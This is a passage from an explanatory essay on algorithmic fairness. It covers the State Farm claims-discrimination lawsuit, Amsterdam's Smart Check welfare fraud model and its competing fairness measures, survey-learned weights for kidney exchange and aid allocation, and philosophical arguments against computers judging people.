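The estimates are rough because the survey had only 151 Black respondents. If it worked like a simple random sample, the 18-point gap in paperwork could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 27 points, and the 9-point gap in speed from 1 to 17. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the paperwork gap. Other differences could still explain it, such as older roofs or larger losses among the Black respondents. Wynn's comparison with her neighbour addresses some of these, but it covers only one pair of claims. A customer who gets a request for more documents also can't tell whether software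 or an adjuster prompted it.

State Farm (2023) emphasized these gaps when it asked the court to dismiss the case. It called the survey's dividing lines arbitrary and said there was no indication that the survey had controlled for anything except race. It also objected that the plaintiffs had not identified the algorithms, explained how they were biased, or shown that they affected either woman's claim. It argued that the Fair Housing Act does not cover claims handling, and that the McCarran-Ferguson Act, a federal law protecting state insurance regulation, blocked the suit anyway.

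Kendall let part of the case go ahead in September 2023. At this stage a judge must accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true and decide only whether they make a plausible case, and she held that they did. She also held that homeowners insurance can count as a service connected with the sale of a home, since lenders require it, and that McCarran-Ferguson did not bar the suit for now. She dismissed the claims under two other parts of the Act, along with Huskey's request for an order changing State Farm's future conduct, because Huskey was no longer a customer.

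The case then slowed over whether the software existed. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* reproduces a February 2024 order in which a magistrate judge, Sunil Harjani, noted that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether any such tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". He told the parties to identify the tools first and postponed the exchange of claims statistics to a second phase. In January 2025, according to the court's *Notification of Docket Entry* (2025), another magistrate judge granted State Farm a protective order and mostly refused the plaintiffs' request to make it disclose more.

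As of February 2026, the parties were still exchanging evidence, and the court had not awarded anything or decided whether the case could proceed as a class action. Insurance Insider's *Will State Farm's AI discrimination suit break the regulatory dam?* describes the case as close to trial, which looks optimistic. Romero (2025) reported in *State Farm hit with lawsuit as policyholders claim AI-driven discrimination* that an elderly, disabled couple in Alabama is making similar allegations against State Farm in a separate suit.

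Obermeyer and colleagues could test the hospital algorithm because they had both the scores and evidence of how sick the patients were. Huskey and Wynn have a survey of customers' experiences but no scores. With State Farm's records, they could run a similar test by comparing how often checks found fraud among Black and white claimants with equal fraud scores. If checks found fraud less often among Black claimants, the scores would be overstating their risk. *State Farm Algorithm Bias Lawsuit*, a page by Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, says Huskey and Wynn want the court to make State Farm monitor or audit its tools for discriminatory effects.

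### Whether "developer bias" is the right name

The term "developer bias" can suggest a prejudiced programmer, but neither the hospital algorithm nor Colossus requires that explanation. The hospital algorithm's developers didn't create the unequal access to care that made cost misleading as a measure of need. The insurer chose the settings for tuning Colossus, so "client bias" would be a more accurate term for a low dollar value per point. The allegations against State Farm involve outside vendors, the company's own data and its decision about what to do with a flagged claim. Calling all of that developer bias could let the insurer blame its supplier.

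The phrase "biased data" has the opposite weakness, because it makes the outcome sound like an accident. Old records affect a new claim only if someone decides to train a model on them. The developers of the hospital algorithm could have trained it to predict something other than cost, and the health systems that bought it could have asked what the score measured before using it to allocate care.

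This is why the definition of developer bias used here includes the people who configure a system as well as those who design and train it. The definition fits emergent bias less well. When an agency extends an online form to people in their eighties, the original designers may have done nothing wrong, and the fault lies with whoever extended it without checking who could use it. It is usually more informative to name the particular choice and the person or company, often more than one, that could have made it differently.

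The same difficulty arises in disparate impact law. Under the Supreme Court precedent that Kendall applied, plaintiffs must identify a defendant's policy that caused the disparity, and defendants are not liable for disparities they did not create. An insurer could therefore argue that its vendor or the history of American housing created the gap. Kendall provisionally accepted that State Farm's decision to automate claims processing with these tools was itself a specific policy, which let the case continue. The plaintiffs still have to prove that the tools exist and caused the delays.

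## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare fraud model

The city of Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications to investigate. When journalists asked, the city gave them the code and several versions of the model, whereas State Farm has resisted disclosing how it screens claims. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the calculations behind a joint investigation with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Such access is rare, and *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are comparatively few independent evaluations of the AI systems that governments use in employment and welfare.

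The city had reason to be careful, because in 2019 it emerged that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), reprinted from MIT Technology Review. The accusations put families into debt and some into poverty, and the government resigned in 2021. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), the report of a later parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy by the Tweede Kamer, concluded that officials had treated people who made small mistakes as fraudsters.

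### From past investigations to a risk score

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators if it looks suspicious. The investigators can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit her home, and her payments may be late during the investigation. Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator, told the reporters that more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing.

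Smart Check was supposed to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated, without bias against vulnerable groups. It also wanted to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay back the excess, as Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains.

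The model was an explainable boosting machine, which builds a score mostly from separate contributions by each feature, so staff can see what raised or lowered the score. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them, such as postcodes.

Amsterdam trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, each with a label for whether the application was "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that these labels were open to interpretation. More than half of the cases were labelled investigation-worthy, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people.

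This makes the scores easy to misread. The city flagged anyone who scored above 0.56, but a score of 0.56 can mean much less than a 56 percent chance of a problem. Suppose only 7 percent of real applicants merit investigation, compared with half of the training cases, and the features are otherwise equally informative in both groups. A score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27 to 1 in the training data. Multiplying by 7/93 to correct for the lower rate among real applicants gives odds of about 0.1 to 1, or a 9 percent chance.

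According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the model in the Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application merited investigation, a second investigated it and a third decided the claim. People therefore reviewed the application before any adverse decision, but by then an honest applicant might already have had investigators in her home.

### The Participation Council objects

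The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. But in March 2022 the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, advised the city to stop it. City staff had presented their plan to the council in autumn 2021.

According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the Council considered it discriminatory to treat someone's year of birth as a sign of fraud. It also thought processing so much personal data to find a small percentage of irregularities was disproportionate, and complained of a lack of transparency and democratic control.

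The Council put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3 percent. Smart Check could find more cases than that, because the city also wanted to catch serious errors by honest people. But the objection doesn't depend on the exact percentage, because the model would score every applicant and most had done nothing wrong.

The city removed age and some other variables, then went ahead. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the reporters that there was "too much emotion" in the Council for it ever to support Smart Check. That seems unfair, since the Council had identified a specific variable that the city removed. Amsterdam's elected council members learned about the project only in March 2023, when the pilot was about to begin.

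Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought correcting the model would never be enough. If the developers removed its bias against migrants, it could still be unfair to migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes. Each correction would leave smaller groups to check, and biases against them would be hard to detect.

### Four measures of one model

The people who merit investigation make up a group's base rate, and an applicant whom the model flags without good reason is a false positive. There are several ways to compare how a model treats two groups:

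- Equal selection rates mean that the model flags the same share of each group.
- Equal false positive rates mean that, among people who do not merit investigation, the model flags the same share in each group.
- Equal precision means that the same share of flags is correct in each group.

Amsterdam chose a fourth measure, the false positive share, which is the number of wrongly flagged people in a group divided by the group's size. Lighthouse Reports calculated the figures for Smart Check's first version.

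| First version of Smart Check | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of these measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse on precision, because flags on them were more likely to be mistakes.

The figures also imply that about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants in the data merited investigation, compared with 47 percent of the Dutch. Both rates are so far above 7 percent that the data can't represent ordinary applicants. The gap could come from real differences in how often people made errors, from whom the caseworkers chose to investigate, or from how they labelled their findings.

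The city chose false positive share because unjustified investigations do harm. It argued that precision focused too narrowly on efficiency. False positive share is also practical, because the city can calculate it without knowing how many errors the model missed.

But even when two groups have the same false positive share, innocent people in one can be more likely to be flagged than innocent people in the other. Suppose the city had cut the non-Dutch figure to 13.7 percent, the same as the Dutch one, while the base rates stayed the same. The wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants would all come from the 40 percent who had done nothing to merit investigation. An innocent non-Dutch applicant would therefore have a 34 percent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 percent for an innocent Dutch applicant.

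### Why the measures conflict

Suppose a city screens two groups of 1,000 applicants. In the first group, 200 people merit investigation, a base rate of 20 percent, compared with 100 people, or 10 percent, in the second. In each group, the model detects 60 percent of the people who merit investigation, with a precision of 50 percent.

In the first group, the model correctly flags 120 people and wrongly flags 120 of the 800 innocent people, a false positive rate of 15 percent. In the second group, it correctly flags 60 people and wrongly flags 60 of the 900 innocent people, a rate of 6.7 percent. An innocent person in the first group is more than twice as likely to face investigation, even though half of the flags are correct in both groups. The selection rates also differ, at 24 percent in the first group and 12 percent in the second.

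Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that tools for predicting whether defendants will reoffend run into this conflict. Her formula, with *p* for the base rate, is:

false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × detection rate

The formula comes from counting flags. The model correctly flags a share of the group equal to *p* times the detection rate, and for each correct flag there are (1 − precision) / precision wrong ones. The wrong flags all fall on innocent people, so dividing the share wrongly flagged by the innocent share, 1 − *p*, gives the false positive rate. In the example, this is 0.25 × 1 × 0.6 = 15 percent for the first group and 0.111 × 1 × 0.6 = 6.7 percent for the second. If precision and detection rates are equal but base rates differ, the false positive rates must also differ.

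The city could make the false positive rates equal, but it would have to give up something else. It could wrongly flag 75 more people in the second group, which would raise that group's rate to 15 percent without finding any more errors. Or it could flag fewer people in the first group. To lower that group's rate to 6.7 percent while keeping precision at 50 percent, it could make only 53 wrong flags and 53 correct ones, so it would miss 147 of the 200 people who merited investigation instead of 80. If the city instead equalized selection rates by flagging 240 people in each group, precision in the second group could not exceed 42 percent, because only 100 people there merit investigation.

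Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result about three conditions for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). The first is calibration, which requires that, for example, 30 percent of the people who score 0.3 in each group merit investigation. The second is that innocent people have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who merit investigation do too. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

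The proof starts from calibration, which makes the scores in a group add up to the number of its members who merit investigation. Let *p* be the group's base rate, *x* the average score of innocent people and *y* the average score of everyone else, with *x* and *y* the same in both groups. Then (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, or (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*(1 − *y*). With base rates of 20 and 10 percent, 1 − *y* must equal 4*x* in the first group and 9*x* in the second. Both equations hold only if *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, so every innocent person scores 0 and everyone else scores 1.

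The theorems rule out equality on all the measures at once, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps together. If precision in the example rose to 80 percent in both groups, the false positive rates would fall to 3.8 and 1.7 percent, and the remaining gap would matter much less to applicants. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the mathematics when it compares the problem to a game of whack-a-mole in which reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another.

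### Reweighting and the live pilot

The city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The model had no feature for nationality or gender, so other features must have acted as proxies.

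The team responded by reweighting the training data, which changes how much each past case counts. Suppose 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants were labelled "investigation-worthy". The developers could count each labelled Western case as 1.25 cases and each labelled non-Western case as 0.83, and swap these weights for cases without the label. Each group would then have the equivalent of 50 labelled cases in 100, and features that merely indicate nationality would no longer help to predict the label. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in these directions.

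This worked on the test data. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and the Pulitzer Center reports that internal tests put the model's accuracy 20 percent above the caseworkers'. But the difference in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The city hadn't looked at parenthood in its bias analysis, but the model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and that gap also widened.

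In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model. The biases changed direction again.

| Stage | Nationality the system wrongly flagged more | Gender the system wrongly flagged more |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30%; non-Western, almost twice as likely | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, test data | Almost no difference | Men, about as much as before |
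| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model also flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold for flagging was too low, which is consistent with the training data containing far too many cases worth investigating. The threshold would have been easy to raise, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

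The 22 percent gap between women and men may partly have been chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men, it would have wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15 percent of the time. If the model wrongly flagged 30 percent of the men, chance would produce such a gap less than 1 percent of the time, so the gap would be much stronger evidence of a real difference.

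The city concluded that the bias test was inconclusive. Its account on openresearch.amsterdam is otherwise more favourable than the journalists'. In the city's account, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produce fewer false positives. The accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports published its data and code, which makes its version easier to check. But privacy law prevented it from getting individual records, so it had to rely on totals the city calculated, and the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results.

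In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. De Koning accepted that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating, but he and others had wanted about another year to improve it. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on Deloitte.

### Who chooses the measure

Reweighting achieved the equality the city had asked for, at least until the city tried the model on new applicants. A system can therefore satisfy a stated measure of fairness, but choosing the measure is a value judgement, and mathematics can only show the trade-offs. Someone who cares most about honest applicants has reason to want equal false positive rates. Someone who thinks a flag should mean the same thing for everyone will prefer equal precision. Someone who distrusts the labels may prefer equal selection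 rates, because that measure doesn't use them.

The law doesn't yet settle the choice either. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a report from Eindhoven University of Technology, finds that lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how far statistical methods overlap with the legal test for discrimination.

Asking the public is another option, but people's answers depend on why they think the groups differ. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people to rate imaginary cancer prediction models. Participants preferred equal accuracy for both racial groups when they knew a model could predict equally well for each, or had no information about this. When they learned that prediction worked better for one group, they tended to rate a model that kept the difference as fairer. The participants were recruited mainly through university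 mailing lists, graduate dormitories and data science groups, so their answers may be a poor guide to what welfare applicants would say.

Benefit recipients may also reject the use of such a model altogether. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports that a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic opposition. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) sets out arguments for challenging governments that profile people by their risk of breaking a rule. De Zwart suggested that the city instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. This is a good suggestion because a false positive would then lead to an unnecessary letter rather than an investigation. None of the four fairness measures accounts for how much harm an error does.

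Supporters of the model reply that human caseworkers face the same conflict but don't state it. Chouldechova's formula uses only the numbers of right and wrong flags, so it applies to caseworkers too. When base rates differ between two groups, caseworkers who are equally precise and equally thorough with both will still wrongly flag innocent people at different rates. Nobody asked Amsterdam's caseworkers to choose which kind of equality mattered most, or to defend their choice.

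By the city's measure, human caseworkers were less biased against vulnerable groups overall than the first model, but the reweighted model looked substantially fairer than the caseworkers on the test data. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that stopping the project was also a decision to return to a biased process. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human agents.

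The comparison gives the city a good reason to examine its caseworkers but only a weak reason to keep Smart Check. The journalists reported that the model had led to more investigations, that its flags were hardly more accurate, and that in the pilot it was biased against the same groups as the caseworkers were. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

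## Kidneys and aid: learning moral weights from people's answers

Amsterdam's officials chose a fairness measure themselves and then adjusted a model to satisfy it. Another approach is to ask people many small moral questions and calculate the weights from their answers. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) worked through this method from start to finish for kidney transplants in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*.

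A kidney exchange serves patients who each have a willing donor with an incompatible kidney. Two patients can swap donors if each donor's kidney is compatible with the other patient. Three or four patients can also swap in a circle, but surgeons must operate on everyone at the same time so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. Finding the best set of swaps in a large pool is too hard for a person, so exchanges in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands use algorithms. Most exchanges give each possible transplant a weight, which a committee often sets in an ad hoc and opaque way.

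An algorithm that only maximizes the number of transplants still has to break ties, and how it breaks them is a moral choice. Suppose one pair has a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B, and two other pairs each have a type B patient and a type A donor. The first pair can swap with either of the others but not both, so one type B patient has to wait. Without further instructions, details of the software determine which one.

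### From opinions to weights

To learn which facts about a patient should count, Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to list four characteristics that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age was listed 80 times as something to consider, behaviour that affects health 53 times, and other aspects of health 44 times. Having dependents came fourth, with 18. The researchers kept the top three. Their instructions had used age as an example, which probably raised its count.

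They then gave each characteristic two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. The combinations made eight imaginary patients, or 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 people each decided who should get the only kidney in all 28 pairs, which produced 8,092 choices.

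To turn the choices into weights, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each choice as a contest between two players. Each patient has a positive score, and if *a* and *b* are the scores of patients A and B, then:

probability that a person chooses A over B = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

If two patients have scores of 1 and 0.25, people prefer the first patient 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 80 percent of the time. Scores of 4 and 1 would give the same result, because only the ratio matters.

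With three or more patients, the scores usually can't match every percentage exactly. In an example from the paper, 63 of 100 people choose A over B, 72 choose A over C, and 58 choose B over C. The best-fitting scores are 1, 0.57 and 0.40, which predict 64, 71 and 59 percent. For the eight imaginary patients, the model gave these scores:

| Imaginary patient | Score | Predicted chance of beating the top patient |
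|---|---|---|
| Age 30, rarely drank, no other illness | 1.000 | |
| Age 30, rarely drank, skin cancer in remission | 0.236 | 19% |
| Age 30, drank heavily, no other illness | 0.103 | 9% |
| Age 70, rarely drank, no other illness | 0.070 | 7% |
| Age 30, drank heavily, skin cancer in remission | 0.036 | 3% |
| Age 70, rarely drank, skin cancer in remission | 0.024 | 2% |
| Age 70, drank heavily, no other illness | 0.011 | 1% |
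| Age 70, drank heavily, skin cancer in remission | 0.003 | Under 1% |

The scores measure how reliably people choose one patient over another, not how much they think is at stake, so a score four times as high doesn't mean that saving the first patient is four times as important as saving the second. If 95 of 100 people prefer A to B, A's score will be 19 times B's, even if they all think the decision is close.

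In the last step, the matching algorithm runs twice. The first run counts every patient equally and finds the largest possible number of transplants. The second considers only sets of swaps that reach this number and picks the one with the highest total score. The researchers used the scores only to break ties because they had never asked anyone whether one patient should come before two others.

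### What the weights changed

Freedman and colleagues ran 20 simulations of each algorithm, each covering five years of daily matching. Both algorithms matched about 62 percent of the pairs who entered the pool. The standard algorithm matched all eight kinds of patient at about this rate, while the new one matched the highest-ranked kind nearly twice as often as the lowest-ranked. Almost all of the change was among pairs who are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

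The researchers then replaced the scores with 1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on down to 0.993, which kept the order but made the gaps tiny. The results hardly changed. When a tie is between two patients, the one with the higher score wins however small the gap is. The size of the gaps matters only when the algorithm compares groups, and this evidently made little difference in the simulations. For example, the original scores favour a group with the top and bottom patients (1.003) over a group with two patients of the second kind (0.472), whereas the new scores favour the second group by 1.998 to 1.993.

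This is reassuring if the scores are slightly wrong, but it also means that how divided people are has little effect on the algorithm's choices. If 51 percent of people prefer one kind of patient to another, the preferred kind wins every tie between the two, just as it would if 99 percent did.

### Asking the same people again

Asking each question once can't show whether people would give the same answer a week later. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this with up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants chose between the patients in 60 pairs, six of which appeared in every session. The researchers varied the order in which the patients and their characteristics appeared, to make repeated pairs harder to recognize. They analysed answers from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, after excluding those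 who had answered less than half of the questions.

They measured stability as how often a person made her more common choice, so the lowest possible figure is 50 percent. In the second study, stability was at least 99 percent for three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and between 85.8 and 87.9 percent for three controversial pairs. Only one pair in the first study really divided people, and its stability was 89.7 percent. Participants therefore departed from their usual answer to a controversial question about 10 to 14 percent of the time.

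Two answers from the same person disagree more often than that. Someone who picks patient A on a random 86 percent of occasions will give different answers on about 24 percent of pairs of occasions (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). In the second study, only 5 of the 52 people always gave the same answer each time they saw a repeated pair of patients.

People don't seem to have changed their answers out of carelessness. In the second study, they had to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2 percent of the time. On the controversial pairs, they also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. Answers were less stable when a person's other answers implied nearly equal priority for the two patients, so many of the changes were probably close calls.

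Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6 percent of all possible pairs on average, while models of different people agreed on 73.4 percent. Some of the disagreement comes from fitting a model to only 60 answers. To estimate how much, the researchers invented respondents who followed fixed rules perfectly, and found that two models of the same invented respondent agreed 88.6 percent of the time. That leaves roughly 9 of the 20 points of disagreement within a person to be explained by real changes in how that person decided.

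Random changes of mind push fitted weights closer together. Suppose 70 of 100 people usually prefer patient A to patient B, and everyone departs from their usual choice 14 percent of the time. About 64 percent of survey answers would then favor A (0.70 × 0.86 + 0.30 × 0.14). The ratio of A's score to B's falls from 2.3 to 1.8, but A still ranks first, and the ranking matters most for breaking ties.

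Close results are more likely to reverse. In one of the controversial pairs, participants chose the first patient 52.9 percent of the time. With only 52 people, sampling error alone is about 7 points either way, so another sample could easily have favoured the other patient. Close choices also reveal the most about how someone weighs one characteristic against another. Some researchers use active learning, in which software picks each question for the information the answer should provide. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that the method's value depends on the modelling assumptions and on how much people's answers vary.

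A person who changes her answer may be indifferent between the two patients, in which case her values are stable. But the choice matters to the patients, and researchers who ask her only once will record an arbitrary answer as a preference. Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating difficult questions on different days when the stakes are high. They studied a small online sample of people with nothing at stake, so doctors or kidney patients might change their answers more or less often.

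### AllotNet

*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) extends the method to humanitarian aid. The model is designed to learn from Allot, a survey in six languages that presents 27 dilemmas about who should receive help when the budget can't cover everyone. AllotNet scores each option on 15 features, including seven ethical criteria, then multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model again. If the totals differ by 1.39, the model predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring option 80 percent of the time.

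AllotNet has eight sets of weights, which represent different moral outlooks, and it mixes them according to facts about the participant such as language, country and how quickly she answers. For example, if a participant's mix is 70 percent the first set, which gives a criterion a weight of 2, and 30 percent the second, which gives it a weight of 1, her weight for that criterion is 1.7. The eight sets contain only 120 numbers, so an auditor could read them all. A small neural network adds a correction that an auditor couldn't read in this way, but the portable version leaves it out. Nowak is withholding the names of the criteria and their weights until August 2030 so that future participants don't learn how the survey scores their answers. Until then, the public can't check whether the weights are readable.

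Nobody has trained AllotNet on real answers. When Nowak wrote the paper, the survey had collected 206 responses from 12 people, all of which he excluded as internal testing. He invented a population with known moral weights, generated 104 million responses from it, and checked whether the model could recover the weights. The model passed all sixteen checks and ranked the seven criteria in the right order, although he acknowledges that two of the checks were weaker than their titles suggest. This is a sensible test of the software, because real people's moral weights are not known and so cannot be compared with the model's results. However, it provides no evidence about what people value, and the real survey will produce far fewer answers to learn from.

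Nowak's main safeguard is that the system may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". The rule resembles some laws against automated refusal, but when money is short, a low place in the queue can have the same effect as a refusal. In a demonstration with 400,000 invented households and a budget of $12 million, about 272,500 couldn't cover their basic needs, and the system planned payments for 109,650 of them. The other 163,000 or so would get nothing unless a reviewer changed the plan, and they might have no decision to appeal.

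The queue also differs from the moral ranking. Of the 1,000 households with the strongest moral claim according to the model, only 384 were due to receive anything, because the planner ranks payments by how much need they relieve per dollar. Relieving the same proportional shortfall counts equally for a family of eight and a family of two, but it costs more for the larger family. The household ranked 281st had almost no income to cover its basic needs, but it got nothing because it was expensive to support. The household ranked 221,544th was only about 6 percent short and got a $40 package. Even if the moral weights perfectly matched people's answers, the developer's choice to maximize relief per dollar would have decided many of these cases.

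### Whose values, and how to combine them

Critics can object that all of these projects ask the wrong people. Freedman and colleagues surveyed online workers, who may not represent the public and had no particular connection to kidney disease. The researchers agree, and say that a real exchange should involve patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff. But patients may disagree with surgeons, and someone would have to decide how much each group's answers count. Still, a published survey lets outsiders see whose answers went into the weights and recalculate them for a different group, which they can't do when a committee sets the weights in private.

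Averages can also hide disagreement. Suppose 60 people would give a kidney first to Ann, then Beth, then Cara, and 40 would choose Beth, then Cara, then Ann. If everyone chooses between the patients in all three pairs, Ann wins 120 of the 300 comparisons, Beth 140 and Cara 40. The Bradley-Terry model gives Beth the highest score, although 60 percent of people prefer Ann to Beth. If the researchers had left Cara out of the survey, Ann would have come first.

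Counting wins like this is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting method. The result is defensible in this example because nobody puts Beth last, while 40 people put Ann last. But Nowak points out that the same method can favour an option that harms a minority, so AllotNet keeps eight sets of weights instead of one. This makes the disagreement visible, but the planner still needs a single set to build its queue, so someone has to combine them. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method can do this perfectly. With three or more options, no rule can always turn individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while also respecting unanimous preferences, ignoring irrelevant options and not simply following one person. Under Nowak's design a person sets the final weights, so at least someone is answerable for the compromise.

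A fitted model also can't account for characteristics that the survey left out. Freedman and colleagues dropped dependents after the first survey, so their algorithm treats a mother of three exactly like someone who lives alone. They could add the characteristic, but six characteristics with two values each would make 64 imaginary patients and 2,016 pairs, too many for anyone to judge. Researchers can instead ask about a random selection of pairs and fit one weight per characteristic, as Boerstler and colleagues did. This assumes that a characteristic has the same weight for every patient, so that having children matters as much for a patient who would gain one year of life as for one who would gain twenty. Freedman and colleagues deliberately excluded race because most participants considered it unacceptable to use, but they warn that subtler bias could remain in the characteristics they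 kept.

The most fundamental objection is that a popular preference can be wrong, however well a system predicts it. Participants in the kidney study preferred to give a kidney to a light drinker with skin cancer in remission than to a heavy drinker with no other illness. They may have blamed the heavy drinker for his condition, or believed that a transplant would do him less good. A doctor could tell them whether a transplant would do him less good, and Freedman and colleagues recommend giving such expert advice to whoever sets the priorities. But medical facts can't settle whether blame should affect who gets a kidney.

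Freedman and colleagues reply that programming a moral theory into the computer would be no better, since philosophers disagree about which theory is right and the theories are too vague to apply directly. That is a good argument against relying on theory alone, but an exchange could instead break ties by lottery. The standard algorithm already matched all eight kinds of patient at about the same rate, and many people would consider that fair. Anyone who wants to replace it needs a reason why a 30-year-old has a stronger claim than a 70-year-old. A survey can show that the public would accept such a policy, which matters for a public service, but the 70-year-old is still entitled to ask for that reason.

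## Language models tested as judges and moral advisers

A 70-year-old passed over for a kidney transplant in favour of someone younger can ask for a reason, which a set of fitted weights doesn't include. A language model can write a page of reasons in seconds, but whether they should count for anything is part of a debate about computers judging people that was already under way in the 1970s. Researchers have since compared language models with federal judges, law students and a newspaper's ethics columnist.

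### Objections in principle

Joseph Weizenbaum was a computer scientist at MIT who wrote ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements back into questions. It dismayed him that some psychiatrists saw this as a step towards automated therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished deciding, which a computer can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgement. His argument against computer judges goes roughly like this:

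1. Judging another person's situation well takes wisdom, which people acquire by living a human life among other people.
2. A computer has no such life, so its intelligence is alien to human concerns.
3. Nobody should give a computer a task that demands wisdom it doesn't have.
4. So nobody should let a computer judge people as a court or a therapist does.

Joseph Weizenbaum thought some tasks would be wrong to give a computer even if it could do them. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had asked what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer and answered "nothing", but Weizenbaum considered the question itself obscene.

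Moor disagreed in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), which he wrote long before his four grades of ethical agent:

1. Whether a computer should make a decision depends on how competently it would decide and what would follow from letting it.
2. Both are matters for testing, so nobody can rule computers out in advance.
3. But a test of competence needs a goal to measure against, and people have to supply the goal.
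4. So computers may make many kinds of decision, but never the decision about what our basic goals and values are, or which of them matter most.

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) make two arguments about weapons that choose their own targets, and both apply more widely. One is that machines can't replicate human moral judgement because no list of rules can capture it. They argue that judgement takes something more, such as moral imagination, the ability to see a fact as a moral consideration, or moral experience, and that machines can't have these abilities.

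Their other argument grants, for the sake of discussion, that a machine could reach exactly the decisions a good person would:

1. Whoever makes a grave decision about a person should make it for the right reasons.
2. A machine doesn't act for reasons at all, because it has no beliefs or concerns of its own.
3. So there is something wrong with letting a machine make the decision, even if it decides correctly.

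They compare the machine to a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war but is unmoved by the suffering those laws exist to limit. Many people would be uneasy about sending him into battle even if he never broke a rule.

### What a model trained on examples escapes

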